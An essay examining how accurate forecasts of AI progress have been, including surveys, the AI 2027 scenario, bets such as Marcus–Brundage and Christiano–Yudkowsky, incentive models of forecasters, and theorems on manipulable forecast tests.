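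Even these respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have left their forecasts too low. Tripling it, at the upper end of the growth that many expected, gives only $19 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual result, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

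Well-informed people also forecast a slowdown in revenue growth that didn't come. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was budgeting for its revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026, and Anthropic was projecting fourfold growth or less. Epoch AI had also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed in July 2025. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's revenue rose from roughly $10 billion to $65 billion in those seven months. A budget may be deliberately cautious, so the companies' projections are weaker evidence of what they believed than forecasts with probabilities would be.

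### Researchers' dates for distant milestones

AI researchers made much larger errors on questions about the distant future. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The seven Millennium Prize problems each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

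The LEAP panel had more recent evidence but also thought such a result unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), from August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% for 2027. An outcome that was given a 10% chance doesn't refute the forecast, but several groups were surprised in the same direction.

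Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews two surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Of the 12 that Alexander could judge some years later, AI had reached six earlier than the median forecast and six later or not yet, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Researchers answered the same questions in 2022. This time AI reached nine milestones, all earlier than forecast. It had reached several of them before the survey began. ChatGPT reached five at about the same time, three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

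Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. Forecasters with this habit can do well while AI progresses at the pace they are used to, but they will be slow to notice a break. Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. In 2016 the researchers' median date for machines outperforming people was 2061 when the question asked about every task and 2138 when it asked about every occupation.

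The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced probabilities that are easier to score. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in several fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

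The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Their errors on AI therefore don't come from a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

A scenario describes a sequence of events, so its author can include turning points that survey questions don't cover. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Clara Collier went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

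In Kokotajlo's story, programs that predict text become chatbots, then learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and finally work together as agents. AI companies took roughly those steps at roughly those times. Kokotajlo also predicted a dispute between the United States and China over chips, but placed it two years too late. He says he reasoned from the obvious next step at each stage and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

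He was wrong about several other things. He expected new chip factories to open faster than they did, and the chip shortage to ease in 2024. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological camps. He also thought companies would develop agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead. Some predictions are hard to grade because he didn't give enough numbers, as he admits about the chip factories.

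Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is impressive, but Collier chose it after much of it had come true, and many other AI scenarios from that year failed. Kokotajlo thinks readers should give his record some weight, "not zero, but not infinite".

His second scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), written with several colleagues, describes AI automating programming, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, progress in the 16 months after publication would match the scenario's first 12 months, leaving the world four months behind.

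These percentages depend on choices by the people who wrote the scenario. In the first grading, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, partly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error. The August grading also left out some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

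The errors went in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Its least accurate prediction was about public concern over AI, and China hasn't merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario. It underestimated revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

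*AI 2027* depicted what Kokotajlo considered the single most likely course, and most of its authors expected events to take longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't mean that the authors' forecasts were too fast.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was accelerating AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. The conclusion rests on one company and on an estimate with a wide range. It also counts against the group's newer model, which was built to improve on the scenario but whose forecast was further from this break. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive run had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large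 by November.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Public predictions about AI, especially dramatic ones, often overestimate how fast it will progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a collection of predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model scored about 37%. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would complete more than four of the difficult tasks on a list by the end of the year.

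Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so this sample overstates how often forecasters in general expect progress too soon. The size of an error matters as well as its direction. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That forecast was less than a year too early, while the researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years too late.

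Revenue forecasts could also be too fast. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario in which AI revenue reached $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) called this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. The two largest companies together reached $100 billion in July, so the verdict depends on whether the forecast was about one company or several.

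Forecasters were most reliably right about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. A simple forecast of no change would also have been right, so this success alone is little evidence of skill. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is stronger evidence, because it predicted both capable AI assistants in 2026 and no boost to economic growth. Someone who was simply optimistic or sceptical about AI would probably have got one of the two wrong.

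### Skill at calling breaks

Most of these results don't test whether anyone can foresee a trend break. Todd's review begins in 2025, after the speed-up, so it tests whether forecasters believed that an existing break would last. Someone who always expects faster AI progress than the consensus would do well over this period without being able to predict when trends change, and would do badly after a slowdown.

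The outcomes also tend to be correlated. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rely largely on tasks that suit reinforcement learning, so Todd's two clear misses probably share a cause. If the scores of Todd's five formal forecasts had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent forecasts.

Question writers also influence the results. The AI Digest's organisers chose topics that matter if automated research leads to a surge in AI progress, and about half their questions were about benchmarks. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects that one LEAP question offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, with no option for someone who expected none of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review, chooses and grades its own predictions. It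 counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Without probabilities or a baseline, no one can tell whether that is a good record, because a forecaster can get more hits by choosing easier questions.

Trend extrapolation is a fairer baseline than the slow consensus. Across the 38 resolved questions, on all topics, in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the formula either.

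Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how accurate extrapolating the trend can be. On the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having been too high on most benchmarks in the AI Digest survey and far too low on revenue. Cotra still placed third among the 421 respondents. For the end of 2026, Cotra forecast an ECI record of 169, equal to the record of 154 at the time plus about a year of growth at the faster rate. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166, and Epoch AI's projection for 1 January 2027 is about 170. The forecast looks good because Cotra accepted the 2024 break and assumed there wouldn't be another.

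The acceleration in *AI 2027* is the best candidate for a break predicted in advance, since the scenario gave both a cause and a date. But it is one case, and its authors had become much less confident by the time the evidence arrived. Anyone who claims a general skill at predicting breaks would also have to predict a slowdown correctly, and the people in this record who tried were wrong, including the companies with access to their own accounts.

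## Why forecasters are rewarded for claims that cannot fail

Few people publish a dated forecast of a slowdown, partly because the date usually does the forecaster more harm than good. A forecaster who wants credit without the risk of blame does better to leave it out. Guive Assadi, whose prediction appears in Taylor's collection of AI predictions, instead stated a number in order "to get credit (or blame)". Assadi gave a less than 30% chance that US unemployment would be above 10% for any six months in the next five years.

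The table gives illustrative points for three ways of predicting a slowdown.

| What the forecaster says | Break by the end of 2027 | Break after 2027 | No break so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Growth will halve by the end of 2027" | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| "Growth will slow down eventually" | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "Growth will halve next year", repeated every year | +3 | +3 | 0 |

Forecasters get less credit for an undated claim because it is less impressive, but they can't be blamed for it because there is no deadline to miss. Suppose a dated forecast gains 3 points if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, while an undated claim gains 1 point if a break ever comes. Someone who thinks a break by the end of 2027 is 40% likely expects to lose 0.6 points by naming that date. If they are sure a break will come eventually, the undated claim is worth 1 point to them. The dated forecast is worth more only when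 the chance of a break before the deadline is above two-thirds, and few people are that confident about any two-year period.

If the audience remembers the hit and forgets the misses, as in the third row, a forecaster's best strategy is to name a date and replace it each time it passes.

### Plateaus without dates and takeoffs with moving ones

When someone suggested 2026 as the year the AI bubble would burst, the AI researcher François Chollet replied, "What cannot go on forever eventually stops." He was talking about investment, but people say the same about AI capabilities.

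In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it misguided to predict AI's future from METR's chart. They argued that GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes was arbitrary, because GPT-4 might score 50% on one reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds and on another averaging 20 minutes. They gave no forecast, and a critique of a measure doesn't need one, but a reader who came away expecting a plateau had nothing to check. METR's estimate for the best model has since risen from under two hours to at least 16, which doesn't count against the essay because it rejected the measure itself. Marcus has also made dated forecasts, including the correct one about how few difficult tasks AI would complete in 2025.

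Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025, before that deadline had passed, he added a later one with more confidence, saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

Moving a date is not a fault in itself. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier, and published its reasons along with the old figures. Moving a date becomes a problem when nobody scores the old one.

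Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all run companies that develop AI. Altman has said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human mental work, will probably arrive during the current US presidential term. Amodei has said that AI will quite likely be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two or three years. Such forecasts can attract investors and staff long before their deadlines. If a forecast of rapid progress brings a company leader an extra 2 points whether or not it comes true, a dated forecast with a 40% chance of success is worth 1.4 points instead of −0.6.

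Loose wording also protects forecasters from being proved wrong. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code. Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines is a poor measure of programming, but someone who counts lines could reach a different verdict.

None of this shows that the leaders are insincere. In Todd's comparison they were only slightly too optimistic, and superforecasters, who had no such money at stake, did worse. The incentive is a reason to check the leaders' forecasts, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

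### Excuses after a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when somebody checks their predictions. Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, describes a project that ran for almost 20 years. Each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The questions left little room for argument about what the expert had predicted.

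Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the introduction to a discussion led by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, notes that many well-informed experts struggle to beat even a random guess. In Tetlock's data, simple rules that extended past trends also outperformed the experts.

When Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, they offered several standard defences. Some said they were only "off on timing" and the event was still coming. Others said their predicted outcome "almost happened". Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could argue that the coup of August 1991 nearly saved it. Others blamed an outside shock, or said that politics is too unpredictable to draw lessons from one case.

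Experts' explanations for their failed forecasts can be true. Tetlock's evidence that they were often excuses came from probabilities the experts had stated beforehand. Suppose an expert thinks two theories of AI progress are equally likely. A slowdown by a certain date has an 80% chance under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second. If the slowdown doesn't come, the expert's confidence in the first theory should fall from 50% to 20%. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier probabilities required. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded rarely worried that they had almost been wrong.

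A forecaster who calls a turning-point forecast "off on timing" concedes the main point, because the date is part of the claim. How far off it was can still be useful information, but no one can measure that unless the forecaster gave a date. One prediction in Taylor's collection was that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 could fit on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter, and Taylor graded the prediction "False, but close".

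### Contests and reputations

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled forecasters who knowingly publish predictions that differ from their beliefs. They assumed that all forecasters have the same information and earn money for both accuracy and publicity. Only those whose forecasts turn out to be exactly right receive publicity, and they share it equally.

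Suppose 20 forecasters agree that an AI trend has a 70% chance of continuing, a 20% chance of slowing down and a 10% chance of speeding up. If they care only about publicity, and those who turn out to be right share it equally, 14 will predict continuation, 4 a slowdown and 2 a speed-up. Each then expects the same share of the publicity, since 70%/14, 20%/4 and 10%/2 are all 5%. Six forecasters therefore predict a break that none of them thinks likely. If they also care about accuracy, more of them move towards the average expectation.

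Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth made by 129 organisations between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to win clients, differed by 0.82. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period, but none of them did in the second.

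Press coverage made this contest attractive to forecasters. *Business Week* printed a profile and photograph of the previous year's most accurate forecaster. Publications had good reason not to name the least accurate one, because that forecaster might have stopped taking part.

The spread of forecasts could have other causes, such as overconfidence or different information among independent forecasters. But the pattern matches the model's prediction, and Laster and colleagues cite a separate finding that forecasters whose firms are named after them also make more unusual forecasts.

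The same data gave little support to the simpler suspicion that forecasters predict whatever suits their employer. The type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. This is only mildly reassuring about AI companies, because they have an obvious interest in forecasts of rapid AI progress, while few firms in the sample had a special interest in a high growth forecast. Laster and colleagues mention a study that did find such a bias in exchange rate forecasts, where importers and exporters have opposite interests.

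Concern for reputation can instead pull forecasts toward the consensus. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), considered forecasters who want to look well informed. Suppose the consensus is that the ECI will grow by 15 points next year, but one forecaster has private evidence, as reliable as the consensus, that points to 5. The honest forecast is the average, 10, and readers who take it as honest will infer that the evidence pointed to 5. Because the forecaster expects growth of about 10, evidence of 5 will probably look poor afterwards. The forecaster therefore announces 12.5, so that readers will infer that the evidence pointed to 10.

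If readers know that forecasters bias their forecasts to help their reputations, they correct for it and the bias no longer helps. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then become imprecise instead of biased. The forecaster can credibly say "slower than expected" but can't credibly give an exact figure such as "10 points", so concern for reputation can itself produce vague forecasts.

Which model applies to someone who calls a trend break depends on what that person stands to gain or lose. The contest model fits a commentator or independent writer whose audience grows after a striking correct prediction, so we should expect them to call breaks too often. An analyst at an institution known for reliability has more to lose from being wrong alone, and we should expect too few calls from them. The economists who missed almost every recession a year ahead fit the second description. They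 also missed booms. An and colleagues took this as a sign that the economists lacked information, but forecasters who stay close to the consensus would also miss both.

Most of the dramatic AI forecasts that reach the public probably come from the contest, because the press and social media pass on unusual claims. But the contest model requires the forecaster to be right occasionally. Laster and colleagues also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists kept phone numbers. Under it, a forecaster gains publicity just by holding an extreme view, since journalists know whom to call for the optimistic or pessimistic side. Such a forecaster's predictions would be consistently high or low, and would not need a deadline.

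### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A stricter audience could demand probabilities and test them, but a clever forecaster may be able to pass without knowing anything. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that this is possible for every test that ends after a set time and that a true expert would almost certainly pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests with unlimited data.

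One simple test compares a forecaster's average probability with how often the event happened. Suppose the event is a trend break in a given quarter. An ignorant forecaster can pass by saying 50% in the first quarter, then 0% whenever the forecasts so far add up to more than the number of breaks and 100% whenever they add up to less. The two totals never differ by more than half a break, so after 40 quarters the average forecast is within 1.25 percentage points of the actual frequency, whatever happened.

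That test is weak, but the theorem covers much harder ones. It has three conditions:

- The test has at most a small chance, ε, of rejecting a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are.
- The tester uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way.
- The forecaster knows the test.

A forecaster can then choose forecasts at random in a way that passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε − δ for every sequence of outcomes, where δ can be as small as the forecaster likes.

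The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, called Nature, who chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who knew the odds Nature was using could pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε by reporting them. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know the odds can do essentially as well with the right random strategy.

Requiring forecasters to make refutable claims doesn't solve the problem either, as Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Falsifiability* (2008). Suppose a tester divides next year's possible ECI gains into ten ranges and asks forecasters to declare one impossible. The tester awards 1 point for the claim and deducts 5 if the gain falls in that range. An expert picks the least likely range, which has at most a 10% chance of occurring. An ignorant forecaster who picks a range at random has a 10% chance of losing the 5 points, whatever the true odds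 are. Both expect to gain at least half a point, so the offer attracts both. Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result for theories that predict an endless series of data.

A date and a threshold therefore make a forecast checkable, but passing the check does not by itself show that the forecaster knew anything. This result depends on its assumptions, though, and Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that refutable claims can expose worthless theories if the true expert can learn more.

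A tester can also ask for a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as the chance of a recovery in 2029 if growth slows in 2028. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, used complete theories of this kind to construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Other options are to limit which theories are allowed, at the risk of excluding the true one, or to rely on forecasters' limited computing power, which may rule out some cheating strategies.

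Comparing rival forecasters is more practical. Let P be the joint probability that an expert gave to everything that happened, and Q the joint probability that an ignorant rival gave to it. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average value of Q/P is at most 1, because weighting each possible Q/P by its probability P leaves the sum of the Qs, which can't exceed 1. The rival's chance of reaching a ratio of 20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20, whatever strategy the rival uses. If the first quarter has no break, the balancing trick fails as soon as a later quarter has one, because the forecaster gave that break a probability of 0%, which makes Q zero. If neither forecaster knows anything, however, the comparison only identifies which of them was less wrong.

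These theorems apply to very capable cheaters with a lot of data. But most people who forecast AI trend breaks face no test, and so few breaks are on record that many ignorant forecasters would pass one by luck.

### The case for vague forecasts

Some forecasts are vague because the forecaster is being honest about uncertainty. Steven Byrnes, whose prediction is also in Taylor's collection, said that the next major approach to AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years" and added that nobody knows. Byrnes would have overstated what he knew by naming a single year.

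Exact figures can also mislead. The AI Futures Project calculated a date of May 2028 for an automated coder, starting from an estimate of how much AI helps programmers that could be wrong by a factor of two. A reader who sees only the month may take it for a measurement. Caveats help, but they can also shield a forecast from blame, as the disclaimer in the sigmoid paper did.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and rounded the probabilities to the broader categories that common phrases express, including phrases recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The extra detail in numerical probabilities was therefore not arbitrary, contrary to what many foreign-policy experts argue.

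Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that coarse categories throw away information, especially from the best forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events. If an event has a 2% chance and a forecaster rounds this up to 15%, the expected Brier score (lower is better) nearly doubles, from 0.020 to 0.037. Rounding a 37% chance up to 50%, also a 13-point shift, raises the score by only 7%.

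Trend breaks are rare in any given quarter, so this finding probably applies to them. But the tournament's questions had clear deadlines and gave forecasters plenty of practice, so its results don't show that anyone can tell a 12% chance of an AI slowdown in 2035 from a 15% one.

Words for probability also mean different things to different people. Friedman and colleagues describe how, during planning for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called its chance of success "fair". The team that worked on the assessment meant odds of about three to one against, but others took the word as encouragement. General David Gray, who was on that team, was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

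Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions of uncertainty rather than replacing the descriptions. Byrnes could keep the range of 5 to 25 years and the warning that nobody knows, and add, say, an 80% chance that the next approach arrives within that range. People could then score the forecast without Byrnes having to narrow the range.

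## Methods that make forecasters commit to end points and reversals

Byrnes could make a vague forecast checkable by adding one number, but most people add such numbers only when asked. Forecasters have tried to get these numbers through bets, task lists, surveys and organised debates between people who disagree.

### Bets

Two people who bet have to agree on an event, a deadline and a way of deciding who won. The odds also reveal something about their beliefs. Someone who stakes a dollars to win b should accept only if they think their chance of winning is above

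a / (a + b)

At odds of 4 to 1, a forecaster who stakes $1 to win $4 needs a chance of winning above 20% to expect a profit. Accepting the bet therefore implies that the forecaster's probability is above 20%, but doesn't reveal its exact value.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive. In early 2022 Christiano set out the terms of a bet between them in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would reach the gold-medal standard. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

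Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money, and measured it in bits. A person earns one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other person gave it. A gold medal would therefore earn Yudkowsky one bit. If there were no gold medal, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit, because both expected that result.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters record such updates in advance, and doing so makes it much harder to claim later that a wrong forecast was almost right.

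OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The gold-winning models all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and had said in advance that a gold without it would change his views somewhat less.

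The result would provide only one bit of information after a four-year wait. Christiano also warned that it would say little about extrapolating trends, because AI mathematics had almost no trend to extrapolate in 2022. He and Yudkowsky had looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would take a comparable risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

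Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are tasks such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and AI must manage at least one of these for Brundage to win.

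If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. By the formula above, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The gap may partly reflect the low cost of losing, since both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins and the result affects only the choice of charity.

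At the end of 2025 Brundage was far behind. As Marcus had forecast, no system had done more than four of the tasks, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* Marcus thought that perhaps none had done any. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. That count is now a year old and predates the 2026 surge in AI mathematics, which makes the proof-checking task look much easier and a major discovery more plausible. Success on the book and screenplay tasks still depends on the taste of a panel of judges.

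*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a newer bet, on whether economic growth will accelerate. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, agreed to the bet in August with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. His side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%.

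The bet's terms close several loopholes. If output per person fell 13% in a recession, returning to its old level would take growth of about 15%, so the bet measures growth from the previous peak. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bet isn't settled until the government publishes its third estimate. The bet ends as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, and later revisions can't reopen it.

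Bets on a reversal are rarer. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) on a crash by the end of 2026. A crash required two of three things: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies have earned far more than that, so Remmelt can no longer win. In the discussion of that piece, Remmelt lowered the estimated chance of winning to a quarter and then to one in eight, a kind of revision people rarely publish when they can simply wait for the result. At one in eight, the bet's expected value to Remmelt was minus $1,250.

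### One likely task and one unlikely task

A forecaster can also commit without an opponent. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five fields and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If any AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, these odds imply a 20% chance that AI does neither, a 60% chance that it does only the easier one, and a 20% chance that it does both. Progress that is slower or faster than Cotra expected would count against the forecast.

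Cotra checked all ten in August, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not yet |
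| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch: arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than forecast. The number of completed tasks alone is weaker evidence for this. The forecast probabilities imply about five completed tasks by 31 December. With about 60% of the period gone, steady progress would have produced three, and AI had completed three or four. The evidence for a faster pace comes mostly from mathematics, where AI was well ahead of the forecast.

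The post describes several problems with the method. "Write a paper" turned out to be ambiguous, because AI had proved new theorems but several readers doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra decided that the two video tasks were too close together, so a small improvement could complete both. Two AI models that helped with the grading gave different answers about the birthday party, and one answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it.

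Cotra also gave percentiles for several quantities. The median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. The upper end was a horizon too long for METR to measure, though Cotra estimated the true horizon in that case at about 40 hours. This forecast allows for progress beyond what the measure can register better than most forecasts do. By early March, Cotra already thought the median was too low.

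### Ranges that cannot all be right

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers about 30 questions with answers due in 2027 or 2030. Half the questions asked for the probability of an event. The other half asked for the low and high ends of a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Participants could get an email each January from 2026 to 2030 reminding them of their answers.

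Nicholas Carlini checked forecasters' ranges for overconfidence years before the answers were known. One question asked respondents for a range they were 90% sure would contain the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that at most half the respondents can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be. Any of them could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0% and 100%".

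This test involves counting how many ranges contain each possible answer. The highest count is the largest number of people who can be right. For example, suppose five people predict that an AI slowdown will come between 2027 and 2029, and five others predict between 2032 and 2040. No year is in more than five ranges, so at least half of the ten people will be wrong.

One such result could be bad luck, because people who are right 90% of the time overall can still disagree sharply on a single question. But Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, among both optimists and sceptics. The test can't identify who is wrong, and it can't detect a group that agrees on a narrow range and is wrong, which is closer to what happened with many benchmark forecasts for 2026.

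### Quantiles from a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, asks its members for forecasts at fixed dates. For an event, members give a probability for each of several dates. For a quantity, they give quantiles, the values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, a member whose 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a test score are 20%, 32% and 50% thinks scores below 20% and above 50% each have a one-in-four chance.

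The LEAP (2025) report on the second round of questions summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and think tank researchers. Participants can explain their reasoning, and they had written 1.7 million words by the first full report.

Quantiles let analysts separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. The total variance of the forecasts is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between their central estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that each of these components made up roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts. If every expert's forecast of a break date had a standard deviation of four years, and their central dates also had a standard deviation of four years, the combined forecasts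 would have a standard deviation of √(16 + 16), or 5.7 years, and a chart of only the central dates would leave out half the variance.

Fixed dates are easy to score but don't ask directly about a break. A forecast of the time horizon in December could describe steady growth, or a pause followed by a surge. Several dates together reveal more. The experts' median forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, imply a chance of about 4% a year until 2030 and about 7% a year in the following decade, provided that it hasn't happened already. The experts were forecasting a faster pace after 2030, perhaps without noticing. (Medians of a group don't have to match any one member's view.)

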